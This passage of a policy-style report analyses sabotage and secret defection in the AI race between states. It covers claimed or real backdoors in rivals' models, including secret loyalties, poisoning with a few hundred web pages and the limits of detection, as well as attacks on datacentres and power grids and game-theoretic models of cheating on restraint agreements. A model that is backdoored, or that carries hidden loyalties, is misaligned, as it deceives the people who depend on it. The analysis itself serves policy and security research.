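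Nvidia had a strong commercial reason to deny the charge, but an equally strong one not to build a backdoor, since its discovery could ruin sales abroad. No public evidence shows that the H20 has one. Beijing may also have welcomed a reason to steer Chinese companies towards domestic chips. But a buyer can't easily inspect the billions of components in a chip or all the software that controls them, so Nvidia's denial alone can't rule out a backdoor.

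American politicians had given Beijing some grounds for suspicion. China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) cited calls by US lawmakers for exported chips to carry tracking functions. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to verify where advanced chips are, which its sponsors wanted in order to catch smugglers. A chip could respond to a message from a trusted server, and a fast enough response would show that the chip was nearby, because no signal travels faster than light. Such checks might also help to verify an arms control agreement.

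A location check that a law openly requires is not strictly a backdoor, because buyers know about it. It also reveals much less than a spy would want and doesn't by itself let anyone turn off the chip. But Chinese buyers would have to accept a function that serves a foreign government, and might fear that a later software update would expand that function. Nvidia's statement also mentions proposals for controls that could disable chips without their users' knowledge or consent. Such controls would be much closer to the backdoor that China alleged.

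### Claiming to have planted a backdoor

Suspicion of a backdoor can have some of the same effects as a real one. Delaney suggests that China could plant backdoors in American training runs "or claim that they have done so", and the United States might then hesitate to use its own models for sensitive work. That would make a decisive strategic advantage harder to achieve, because the advantage depends on putting AI to military use. Delaney gives no example of a state making such a claim.

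A claim that a model has a backdoor can stop officials from using it even if they think the claim is almost certainly false. Suppose they are deciding whether to put the model in charge of a military system. They gain *G* if the model is clean and lose *L* if it has a backdoor, and they think the probability of a backdoor is *p*. They should use the model only if (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*, which means *p* must be below *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*). If the possible loss is 99 times the gain, the limit is 1 per cent. A claim that raised their estimate from 0.5 to 1.5 per cent would then lead them to reject a model they would otherwise have used.

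The claim should raise the estimate only if a state with a real backdoor is more likely to announce it than a state without one is to bluff. If it were three times as likely, 0.5 per cent would become about 1.5 per cent. If the two were equally likely, the estimate would not change. The claim might even lower the estimate, because a state with a working backdoor usually has good reason to keep quiet. An announcement would set off a search, and the state could lose the backdoor. But it might still speak up if it wanted to stop the rival from using the model, or thought the rival was about to find the backdoor anyway.

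A state's claim to have planted a backdoor in a rival's model would be more convincing with evidence that the state had been inside the project, such as an unpublished document or a sample of private training data. This wouldn't prove that it had planted anything, because a spy could have copied the same material without changing the model. Demonstrating a trigger would be much stronger evidence, but it would let the victim study the backdoor and perhaps remove it. The state could then claim to have planted others, which the victim would find harder to dismiss because the first claim was true.

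The poisoning experiments make a bluff more plausible, since a state could say it had needed only a few hundred web pages. Detection tools can find some backdoors, but a clean result doesn't prove that a model has none, particularly if the claimed backdoor is a secret loyalty. A detailed claim is easier to check because the victim knows what to look for. A bluffer would do better to stay vague, though a vague claim is less convincing.

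Bluffing is also risky. A government that openly claimed to have sabotaged a rival's model would be confessing to a hostile act it hadn't committed, and might face retaliation. It could instead leak the story through a supposed defector, but the rival might not trust the defector.

The effect of a successful bluff would depend on how the victim responded. The victim could keep using the model where people or separate software check its work, but withhold it from weapons and military networks. That would reduce the model's military value but preserve much of its commercial and research value. If officials insisted on a new model trained only on checked data, the country would have to repeat an entire training run.

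## Attacks on datacentres and their power supply

The owner of a datacentre knows almost at once when it loses power or cooling, whereas a backdoor may stay hidden for years. An attacker can still hide who caused the failure. The victim's losses then depend mainly on how long repairs take.

### Failures that last hours and failures that last months

Electricity reaches a large datacentre through high-voltage lines and a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. If the supply fails, batteries usually power the site for a few minutes while generators start. Some AI sites have less backup because an interrupted training run can resume from its last checkpoint. In July 2024 a fault on one transmission line in northern Virginia led about 60 datacentres, together drawing 1,500 megawatts, to switch to backup power almost simultaneously. Operators reconnected them to the grid over the following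 hours.

Training chips use so much electricity that they must slow down or shut off soon after the coolant stops flowing. Clancy and Naugle put the electricity use of a rack of these chips at 100 kilowatts or more, compared with 15 to 30 for a rack that answers users' questions. In November 2025 a cooling failure at a datacentre near Chicago halted trading at CME Group, a large derivatives exchange, for more than ten hours.

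A cut network cable affects customers more than it affects training. The chips in a training run exchange data constantly, but if they are all at one site they need little contact with the outside world. Crews can often repair a cable on land within a day or so.

Broken equipment can take years to replace. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks in 2025, and a company that loses its chips has to wait behind other buyers for new ones. Fire can destroy both the machines and the data on them. A battery fire at a South Korean government datacentre in September 2025 knocked out more than 600 online systems, and officials needed many weeks to restore them.

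Companies are trying to depend less on the grid. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) found that two-thirds of the giant datacentres proposed in 2025 would rely on grid power alone. The institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) covers proposals from the first half of 2026, in which the largest projects would generate all their own power and more of the others would combine the grid with on-site generators. A site with its own gas turbines can keep running through a blackout, but it needs a steady supply of fuel.

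### How much computing power one site holds

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that in November the largest site, Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle, could draw about 1,037 megawatts for its computers. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The next largest sites were Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, at 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, at 824.

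Colossus 2 has the most computing power. In July Epoch AI estimated it at the equivalent of 1.475 million Nvidia H100s, a chip that researchers use as a unit of measurement. According to Epoch's *Largest AI Data Center*, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s by the end of 2025, so Colossus 2 would hold about 7 per cent of that total. Its true share is probably lower, because manufacturers have sold many more chips since then and Epoch has cut its estimate of the site's electrical power from 1,246 megawatts to 946.

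An attacker would have to disable dozens of sites to remove most of the world's AI capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites, which hold an estimated 44 per cent of that capacity. But one site can hold a large share of a single company's chips, and perhaps all those used to develop its next model. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

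Chinese sites seem to be smaller than American ones. Epoch estimates that Huawei's datacentre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2. The United States therefore has larger individual targets, but it would also have more computing power left after losing one.

### The attacks on Ukraine's grid

On 23 December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian regional power companies. It was the first publicly known blackout caused by a cyberattack. The hackers had been inside the companies' networks for months. That afternoon they took over the operators' controls and disconnected about 30 substations. They also wiped computers, and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers couldn't report the outage.

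Engineers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand, restoring electricity to every customer within about six hours. By a Ukrainian estimate, the attack kept up to 73 megawatt-hours from customers, an amount the computers at New Carlisle could use in about four minutes. The hackers had also disabled equipment for controlling substations remotely, so the power companies' staff had to operate some substations manually for months.

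In 2020 the US Justice Department charged six officers of Russian military intelligence over this and other attacks. Russia has denied involvement.

A second attack, in December 2016, cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. The industrial security firm Dragos later concluded that the hackers had also tried to disable devices that protect equipment from dangerous currents, and that this might have caused physical damage when engineers restored the power. A mistake in the hackers' code made this part of the attack fail.

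### Volt Typhoon

In May 2023 Microsoft reported that a Chinese state group it named Volt Typhoon had broken into infrastructure organisations in Guam and elsewhere in the United States. In February 2024 American agencies and several allied governments said that the group had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some for at least five years.

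The agencies judged that the group's choice of victims did not fit ordinary espionage. They concluded with high confidence that it was preparing to disrupt physical systems during a crisis or war. The group mostly used stolen passwords and tools already on its victims' computers, which made its activity look like routine administration. Dragos found that the group had stayed in the network of a small public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, for more than 300 days and had taken information about the layout and operation of the grid.

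China denies responsibility. Its foreign ministry has described Volt Typhoon as a criminal ransomware gang. In 2024 the country's virus emergency response centre published reports accusing US agencies of inventing the story to win funding and preserve their surveillance powers. The reports also said that American hackers plant false clues pointing to other countries.

The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the intrusions at a private meeting in Geneva four months earlier. American officials present took the remarks as a warning about US support for Taiwan. The report relied on unnamed sources, and Beijing has not confirmed it.

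The intrusions are well documented by private firms, governments and at least one named victim. Outsiders can't check all the evidence linking the intrusions to China, and the agencies inferred the group's purpose from its behaviour. There is no public evidence that the group has caused a blackout or entered an AI datacentre. A government that found such access in its own grid would still have to plan for losing power when it most needed it.

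### Why lasting damage is hard to do with software

The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that state hackers have to trade off speed, intensity and control. To do serious damage, they have to learn how a particular system works while staying hidden. If they hurry, they are more likely to make mistakes or get caught. If they release a program that spreads by itself, they can do a lot of damage quickly but can't choose whom it hurts.

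Attackers can lose control of malware once they release it. NotPetya, a program that American and British officials blamed on the Russian military, began in Ukraine in June 2017, wiped computers around the world and also hit the Russian oil company Rosneft. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion.

A power station or datacentre also has defences that don't depend on detecting the intruder. Protective devices disconnect equipment before it overheats or overloads, and staff can take over by hand. The Ukrainian engineers restored power within hours because their transformers still worked. To cause a delay of months, an attacker would also have to defeat the protective devices, and the site's owner may replace the software the attacker has studied.

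Hendrycks and colleagues are more confident about what cyberattacks can do. They suggest a rival could visibly disrupt a project by attacking a datacentre's cooling or a nearby power plant, and think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary. The Ukrainian attacks support the claim that hackers can cut off power, but not that they can keep it off.

Cyberattacks can cause severe physical damage. In a 2007 test, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a 27-ton diesel generator by sending it commands that made it work against the rest of the grid. Stuxnet broke centrifuges at a real plant. The Idaho researchers controlled the whole test, and the attackers behind Stuxnet prepared for years, so neither case suggests such damage is easy to cause. AI agents that can study unfamiliar systems might shorten the preparation, but the attacker would still need to be right about how the equipment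 behaves.

### Cut cables and hired arsonists

Physical attacks break equipment more reliably, and the attacker may still escape blame. In several recent cases, investigators found the damage immediately but could not establish who was responsible or whether it was deliberate.

| Incident | Damage | Time to restore | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf substation, California, April 2013 | Cut fibre cables, gunfire damage to 17 transformers | 27 days | Nobody charged |
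| Moore County, North Carolina, December 2022 | Gunfire damage to two substations, 45,000 customers without power | About four days | Nobody publicly identified |
| C-Lion1 data cable, Baltic Sea, November 2024 | Cable cut | Ten days | A Chinese ship came under suspicion, intent unproven |
| Estlink 2 power cable, Baltic Sea, December 2024 | Cable cut | About six months | A Finnish court dismissed the case against a tanker's officers for lack of jurisdiction |

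None of these incidents is known to have been a state operation. At Metcalf, the electricity company rerouted power and avoided a major blackout, though repairs took nearly a month. Repair time depends heavily on the type of equipment. The undersea power cable took about 18 times as long to repair as the undersea data cable.

A state can also pay criminals to do the damage. In March 2024 a group of men set fire to a warehouse in east London that held supplies for Ukraine, including satellite equipment. Dylan Earl had arranged the attack with the Russian mercenary group Wagner over Telegram, and a British court sentenced him to 17 years in prison in 2025. A state that hires criminals avoids sending its own officers, but the criminals tend to leave records of messages and payments, and they may talk once they are arrested.

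### Iranian strikes on Amazon's datacentres

At least one state has already attacked datacentres openly. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. American and Israeli strikes had killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, the day before, according to a Reuters report carried by Tuoi Tre News. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reported that Iran had confirmed targeting Amazon's infrastructure. It also cited the Uptime Institute, which called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of AWS's size.

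AWS said drones had directly hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and another drone had hit near a site in Bahrain. Clancy and Naugle instead attribute the damage in Bahrain to debris from a downed drone. The strikes damaged buildings and interrupted power, and water used to put out fires caused further damage.

Cloud companies divide each region into availability zones, groups of datacentres far enough apart that a local failure should affect only one zone. The attack took two of the UAE's three zones offline at once. Kahn (2026) reports that banking and payments were among the services affected. Two months later, AWS still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted and expected recovery to take several more months (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026).

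Bahrain fared worse, because a second zone there failed in April and took the whole region offline. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reported that AWS said on 15 September it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. AWS promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reported that most customers had already moved elsewhere because AWS had urged them to leave after the first strike.

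In July Iran's Revolutionary Guards said their cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). The claim remains unconfirmed, and the lack of service there is not evidence either way because the region had been offline since April.

Iran also threatened other sites, including Stargate UAE, a $30 billion AI datacentre then under construction in Abu Dhabi. In April its armed forces published a video with a map of the datacentre's supposed location. They did not carry out that threat, but the UAE is now revising its plans for the surrounding five-gigawatt campus, six people familiar with the matter told Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times).

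The first gigawatt would go ahead with extra protection, while the rest would probably move to several sites around the country. Officials are considering drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and spare power and cooling systems. They may also put some buildings underground and the most sensitive data inside mountains. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said only that work was progressing as planned and that it keeps the details under review.

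The damaged Amazon sites served general cloud customers, and there is no public report that the strikes interrupted the training of a leading model. The strikes show that relatively cheap drones can put a datacentre out of use for more than six months. The attacker was already at war and made no effort to hide, so the case is weak evidence about whether a state would attack a datacentre in peacetime.

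### Building underground

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably protect a very large datacentre. They say one built above ground has no defence against hypersonic missiles, which can manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound. Building it underground would take three to five times as long, adding several years, and would bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. An underground datacentre would also be hard to cool, and very hard to expand if the next model needed ten times as many chips. Insiders and hackers could still attack it, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

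They cite no source for the construction times or the cost, and don't say how large the datacentre would be. At Stargate UAE's price per gigawatt, a five-gigawatt site would cost $150 billion above ground. A total of several hundred billion dollars could therefore mean that building underground doubles the cost of a site that size, or multiplies the cost of a smaller one by ten.

Their claim about missiles is also too absolute. In May 2023 Ukraine used an American Patriot system to shoot down a Russian Kinzhal, which Moscow calls a hypersonic missile. But air defences have to keep succeeding. If ten missiles were fired, a battery with a 90 per cent chance of stopping each one would have only a 35 per cent chance of stopping all ten.

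Delay may be a stronger argument against building underground than cost. By the paper's estimate, an underground site would take six to ten years to build if an ordinary one takes two. The record for a single site now doubles every seven months. If that continued for even four extra years, the largest site above ground would be more than 100 times as powerful as a bunker designed to match today's record. Shortages of electricity and chips may well slow the trend, but even with much slower growth, the bunker would be far less powerful than the largest site above ground.

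A bunker makes more sense for things that need little power. Copies of a model's weights, checkpoints and training code would fit in a small room, and a company that kept them safe could start again elsewhere after losing a datacentre.

### Spreading the work across sites

A company could also train one model across several sites, so that a single strike could not stop it. Google said in 2023 that it had trained its Gemini Ultra model across multiple datacentres. *Data Centers 2026*, an industry newsletter, describes training across buildings and campuses as a growing focus and cites Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus.

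If a company divided a 100-day run equally between five sites and lost one halfway through, the other four would need 62.5 days to do the remaining 50 days of work. The model would be about 12 days late. To delay it by 200 days, close to China's average lag of seven months, an attacker would have to destroy four of the five sites, which would take a large and obvious military campaign.

The sites have to exchange a lot of data, however. For a model with one trillion weights, a full set of updates at two bytes each comes to two terabytes, which takes 16 seconds to send over a link carrying one terabit per second. If the sites did this at every training step, the chips would spend much of their time waiting. KultureGeek's *Les Émirats vont disperser et fortifier leur mégaprojet de data centers IA* notes that the dispersed sites the UAE plans would need very fast links and be harder to run as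 a single supercomputer.

Less frequent exchanges reduce the problem. Google DeepMind researchers reported in 2023 that groups of chips could train separately for 500 steps between exchanges without making the final model worse. They tested this on models far smaller than today's leading ones, so it is uncertain how much a company would lose by relying on this method for its largest training run.

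Fast repair is a weaker defence. Engineers can restore a network link or restart a cooling system quickly, and a company can keep spare transformers. But AWS, one of the world's richest technology businesses, had not restored its Bahrain region six months after the first strike. Its customers recovered mainly by moving to other regions with spare capacity. A company that lost a million chips would find it much harder to rent replacements, because few other sites are that large and their owners are already using them.

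The claim that large datacentres can't be protected therefore holds best for a company with most of its chips at one or two sites. A company with many well-separated sites can limit the damage from a missile or a power cut. But those sites usually run the same software and have the same administrators, so an intruder who reached the shared systems might stop every site at once.

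## Why secret defection is tempting

Secret defection means breaking a restraint, agreed or tacit, while appearing to keep it. A government might have promised to limit its own AI work, for example, or to leave a rival's alone. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps explain when a government would expect to gain from secret defection.

### Racing, spying and sabotage under a promise of restraint

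The most rewarding way to cheat is to keep building more advanced AI after agreeing to a limit. If two countries agreed to train no models above a certain size, one could build an undeclared datacentre, or misreport what its declared ones were computing. It would then have the next generation of models to itself. But the largest datacentres use as much electricity as a city, so one that size would be hard to hide. A country could more easily conceal research into better training methods, which needs fewer chips.

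A country can also spy while claiming to show restraint. Governments rarely promise not to spy at all, but in September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither country would carry out or knowingly support online theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. By late 2018 a senior NSA official was accusing China of breaking the agreement, which China denied. Spying can help a follower catch up, but stolen secrets alone don't take it past the leader. An operation that steals secrets may also show whether the other side is keeping its promises, so spying can help protect an agreement too.

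A state that sabotages a rival while promising restraint gains only by slowing the rival's project. The damage that is easiest to pass off as ordinary failure is also small.

A country might also keep to an agreement while secretly preparing to leave it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers an agreement that relies on restrictions built into both sides' chips. One side could secretly work out how to get around the restrictions, then start racing again. If the other side took longer to free its own chips, the defector could build a lead.

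### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at RAND in 1950, and fellow mathematician Albert Tucker later named it. Police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both stayed silent than if both betrayed.

Two countries that have promised restraint could be in the same position. In this table of illustrative payoffs, the first number in each pair is the country's own payoff and the second is its rival's.

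| | Rival keeps the promise | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Country keeps the promise | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Country cheats | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival keeps its promise, the country gets a payoff of 5 by cheating and 3 by restraint. If the rival cheats, it gets 1 by cheating and 0 by restraint. Cheating is better in both cases, so two countries that reason this way end up with 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had shown restraint.

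Secrecy makes the temptation stronger. A state that cheats in secret can keep getting a payoff of 5 until someone finds out. If its rival could see the cheating at once and respond in kind, that payoff would soon fall to 1.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies this choice to two governments considering a pause in AI development. Both prefer a mutual pause to a race, but without monitoring, each does better by advancing, whatever the other does. With the payoffs above, each government would pay at most 3 − 1 = 2 for monitoring, because that is how much more it gains from a mutual pause than from a race.

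### How likely detection has to be

Rival governments deal with each other for years, so a country that cheats today may suffer for it later. In the table, the payoff from cheating on a rival that keeps its promise (the temptation, *T*) is 5, the payoff from mutual restraint (*R*) is 3, and the payoff when both cheat (*P*) is 1. The weight *d*, between 0 and 1, is how much a payoff in the next round counts compared with the same payoff now.

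Suppose the rival detects cheating with probability *q* in each round, and both countries cheat forever after a detection. A country that always keeps its promise gets *R* now, *dR* for the next round, *d*²*R* for the one after, and so on, for a total of *R* ÷ (1 − *d*).

A country that cheats once gains an extra *T* − *R* straight away. With probability *q* it is then stuck with *P* instead of *R* in every later round, a total loss of *d*(*R* − *P*) ÷ (1 − *d*). With probability 1 − *q* it escapes, and both sides carry on as before. Restraint holds if the immediate gain is no greater than the expected loss:

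*T* − *R* ≤ *q* × *d*(*R* − *P*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

Solving for *q* gives the lowest chance of detection that will keep both sides to their promises:

*q* ≥ (1 − *d*)(*T* − *R*) ÷ (*d*(*R* − *P*))

A country that plans to cheat in every round until it is caught faces the same condition. With *R* at 3 and *P* at 1, the formula gives these results:

| Weight on the next round (*d*) | Temptation (*T*) | Lowest chance of detection per round |
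|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 11 | 44% |

The weight *d* depends on how patient a government is and how likely it thinks the race is to continue. A government that discounts the future by 5 per cent a round, and sees a 5 per cent chance that the race will end before the next round, has a *d* of about 0.9. If it raises its estimate of that chance to 47 per cent, *d* falls to about 0.5, and only certain detection will deter it. An agreement could therefore hold for years and fail as automated AI research came close, even if inspectors were as good as ever at catching cheats.

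A larger prize also weakens restraint, because it raises *T*. A government might think that the first country to automate AI research would gain a decisive strategic advantage, and that some country was about to do it. With *d* at 0.5 and *T* at 11, the formula gives 400 per cent, so no amount of detection would be enough.

Detection in this game means learning enough to act, so a victim of sabotage has to notice that something is wrong and then establish who did it. If it has a 30 per cent chance of noticing the sabotage, and then a 30 per cent chance of attributing it, the chance of detection, *q*, is only 9 per cent, below the 11 per cent needed in the most favourable case in the table.

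Slow detection also makes defection more tempting. If detection is certain but takes *k* rounds, the cheat collects *T* in each of them, and restraint holds only if *d*ᵏ is at least (*T* − *R*) ÷ (*T* − *P*). With the original payoffs and *d* at 0.9, detection has to come within six rounds, or 18 months if a round lasts three months. Stuxnet, by comparison, stayed hidden for three years. *Agreements Have a Clock* makes the same point about its own game: discounting would reduce the cheat's loss from a late discovery, so deterrence would need more monitoring.

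False alarms make restraint even harder. Suppose that in 5 per cent of rounds an ordinary failure looks like sabotage and ends the agreement. Keeping the agreement is then worth less, because it may collapse anyway. With *d* at 0.9 and *T* at 5, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 11 to 21 per cent. Even if nobody cheated, the agreement would last only 20 rounds on average.

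The formula also assumes that a government that caught a spy would punish its rival harshly, by abandoning the agreement for ever. Few governments would end a valuable arms agreement over spying, and their rivals would know that. If both sides instead cheated for three rounds and then returned to restraint, the chance of detection needed to deter spying would be 41 per cent. Spying may therefore be hard to deter even though the gain from each operation is small.

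### RAND's condition for a dilemma

Racing for advanced AI is a prisoner's dilemma only if the prize is large compared with the danger. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) derive this condition in the RAND report *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, two countries each choose, without knowing the other's choice, either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one of them then develops artificial general intelligence (AGI).

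The country that gets there first receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If either country accelerates, both also pay a cost *c* for the extra risk, such as losing control of the AI, its misuse to make weapons, or a war between great powers. Two countries going at the same pace have equal chances of coming first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*, which is less than a half. These are the expected payoffs to the country choosing the row:

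| | Rival at baseline pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline pace | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| Accelerates | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* |

A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) from its better chance of coming first, and loses *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the game is a coordination game, in which each country wants to do whatever the other does. Both would then prefer the slower pace if they could trust each other to keep to it.

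Suppose coming first is worth *A* = 10 to a state, losing the race is worth *B* = 2, and secret defection raises the state's chance of coming first by *x* = 25 percentage points. The better chance is then worth 0.25 × (10 − 2) = 2, so defecting is worthwhile only if the shared loss it causes is less than 2.

| What happens | Payoff if *c* = 1 | Payoff if *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline pace | 6 | 6 |
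| Country accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
| Country holds back alone | 3 | 1 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |

When the shared cost is 1, a country gains by secretly accelerating while its rival holds back. When the cost is 3, the same move leaves it a point worse off. It would still accelerate out of fear, rather than for gain, if it thought its rival was doing so, because it would then score 3 instead of 1.

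Abraham and colleagues also extend the game over many rounds, in each of which AGI fails to arrive with probability *p*. Until it arrives, the countries earn smaller returns from ordinary progress. Each gets *C* if both hold back, while a country that accelerates alone gets *F*. If each country picks a pace and sticks to it, mutual restraint holds when

((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*

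In the example with *c* at 1, the second bracket equals 1. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, holding back has to earn just over 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, the difference has to be more than 1. The two games differ, but the factor (1 − *p*) ÷ *p* has the same form as (1 − *d*) ÷ *d* in the detection formula. In both games, restraint becomes harder as the end approaches.

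If countries can react to each other's past choices, they can also sustain the slower pace by threatening to race permanently if another country speeds up. This works when AGI seems distant and countries benefit more in the meantime from mutual restraint than from mutual acceleration. But Abraham and colleagues note that a country can punish only the cheating it detects.

Their argument depends heavily on the assumption that the shared cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so once a rival has started, joining it adds no danger. If a second reckless project raised the risk much further, a country might do better to hold back even after catching its rival accelerating. They list this among the assumptions that future models could change.

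### Mutual sabotage and first strikes

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, adds sabotage to the game between the United States and China. In the single-round version, economic growth is highest if both countries cooperate, but they end up sabotaging each other. Under MAIM, by contrast, the threat of sabotage is supposed to make carrying it out unnecessary.

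Root then adds repeated rounds, pre-emptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might make possible. Each addition makes the rivalry more intense and less stable. For example, when pre-emptive strikes are possible, a country that expects an attack may want to strike first, and a rival that realises this has a reason to strike even sooner. A secret operation can set off this process if the victim takes it for the start of an attack.

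The result for repeated rounds is more surprising, because repetition usually helps cooperation by giving each side something to lose later. The explanation is probably that one round can change the balance of power in the next. A rival's new weapon or surprise attack can leave a country unable to retaliate. If governments expected one round to settle the contest, they would give little weight to later rounds, and *d* would be low.

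Finally, Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous systems. These risks could create conditions for states to cooperate to prevent proliferation. Abraham and colleagues reach a similar conclusion through their shared cost *c*. Both results require the danger to be large enough and governments to believe that it is.

### Knowing more about a rival

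Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found in *Racing to the Precipice* that good information about rivals can make a race more dangerous, even though it lets each side check its fears against the facts. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

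The teams also have a level of enmity *e*. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When it is 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds. The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity (*e* = 1, *μ* = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Lower enmity, small differences in capability (*e* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

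A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's can't tell whether taking a risk would win it the race, so it takes fewer risks. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if that capability is low. When both teams know both capabilities, the leader cuts safety whenever the other team is close behind. This makes full knowledge the most dangerous condition when enmity is high. When enmity is lower and the teams differ little in capability, full knowledge is safer than partial knowledge, but ignorance is still safest.

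In this model the more capable team always wins a race with full information. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance greatly raises a side's chance of winning. If the two sides' performance levels are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first side's chance of winning is e^(*mk*₁) ÷ (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)), where e here is the mathematical constant and *m* measures decisiveness.

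They found that full information is more dangerous than private information only when *m* is high. In one example, where capability ranged from 0 to 1.44, full information became more dangerous at an *m* of about 6. At that level, a performance lead of 0.5 gives a 95 per cent chance of winning. In less decisive races, full information is safer because a leader gains little by cutting safety to stay ahead, and some states learn that they are too far apart for risk-taking to help.

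The difference between these results matters for AI because nobody knows how decisive a lead would be. If automated research turned a lead of a few months into lasting dominance, learning that a rival was close would push both sides to take more risks. If the follower usually caught up, the same information would do less harm and might calm them.

### When spying steadies a race

Emery-Xu and colleagues liken full information to a world in which spies make secrets impossible to keep. Without good spies, a state can overestimate its rival, as the US Air Force did in the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. In 1961 American officials learned that the Soviet Union had four long-range missiles, while the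 United States had 40.

Better information earlier might have prevented some of the build-up, but the United States had more than 1,000 such missiles by 1965, four years after it learned the truth. The atomic bomb project began out of fear of a German bomb, and it continued after Allied intelligence found by late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near building one. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail. Reassuring news is probably most useful before a country has built a large programme.

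Other cases suggest an advantage to secrecy. When the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, the United States realised it was behind and hurried to launch its own four months later. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme, which produced its first bomb in 1979, and its rivals did not start programmes in response. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, and each has other possible explanations, so they don't test it.

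Secrecy could also make governments assume the worst. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that racing is likely to promote secrecy. Spying can make a race more stable if it shows that a rival is further behind than feared or is keeping its promises. It can also make cheating easier to detect. If inspections gave a 5 per cent chance of catching a cheat in each round and spies raised it to 15 per cent, the chance would exceed the 11 per cent threshold in the repeated game. However, a government may be reluctant to show its evidence because doing so could expose the spy.

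In the models, spying reveals a rival's capability, but stealing weights or methods also changes the capability gap between the two sides. In *Racing to the Precipice*, when both teams know everything, the leader's safety level is its capability lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.6, the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. If theft halves the lead to 0.3, the chance rises to 70 per cent. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a later model of risky technology races, a laggard facing a moderately hostile leader doesn't use the technology until it catches up. Theft could let the laggard catch up before anyone has made the technology safe.

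Spying also worsens a race if the victim discovers it and thinks it is preparation for sabotage. The victim may then respond as if an attack were coming, even if the intruder only wanted to check on an agreement. Spying from outside, by satellite or through published records, carries less of this risk than entering a rival's training systems.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

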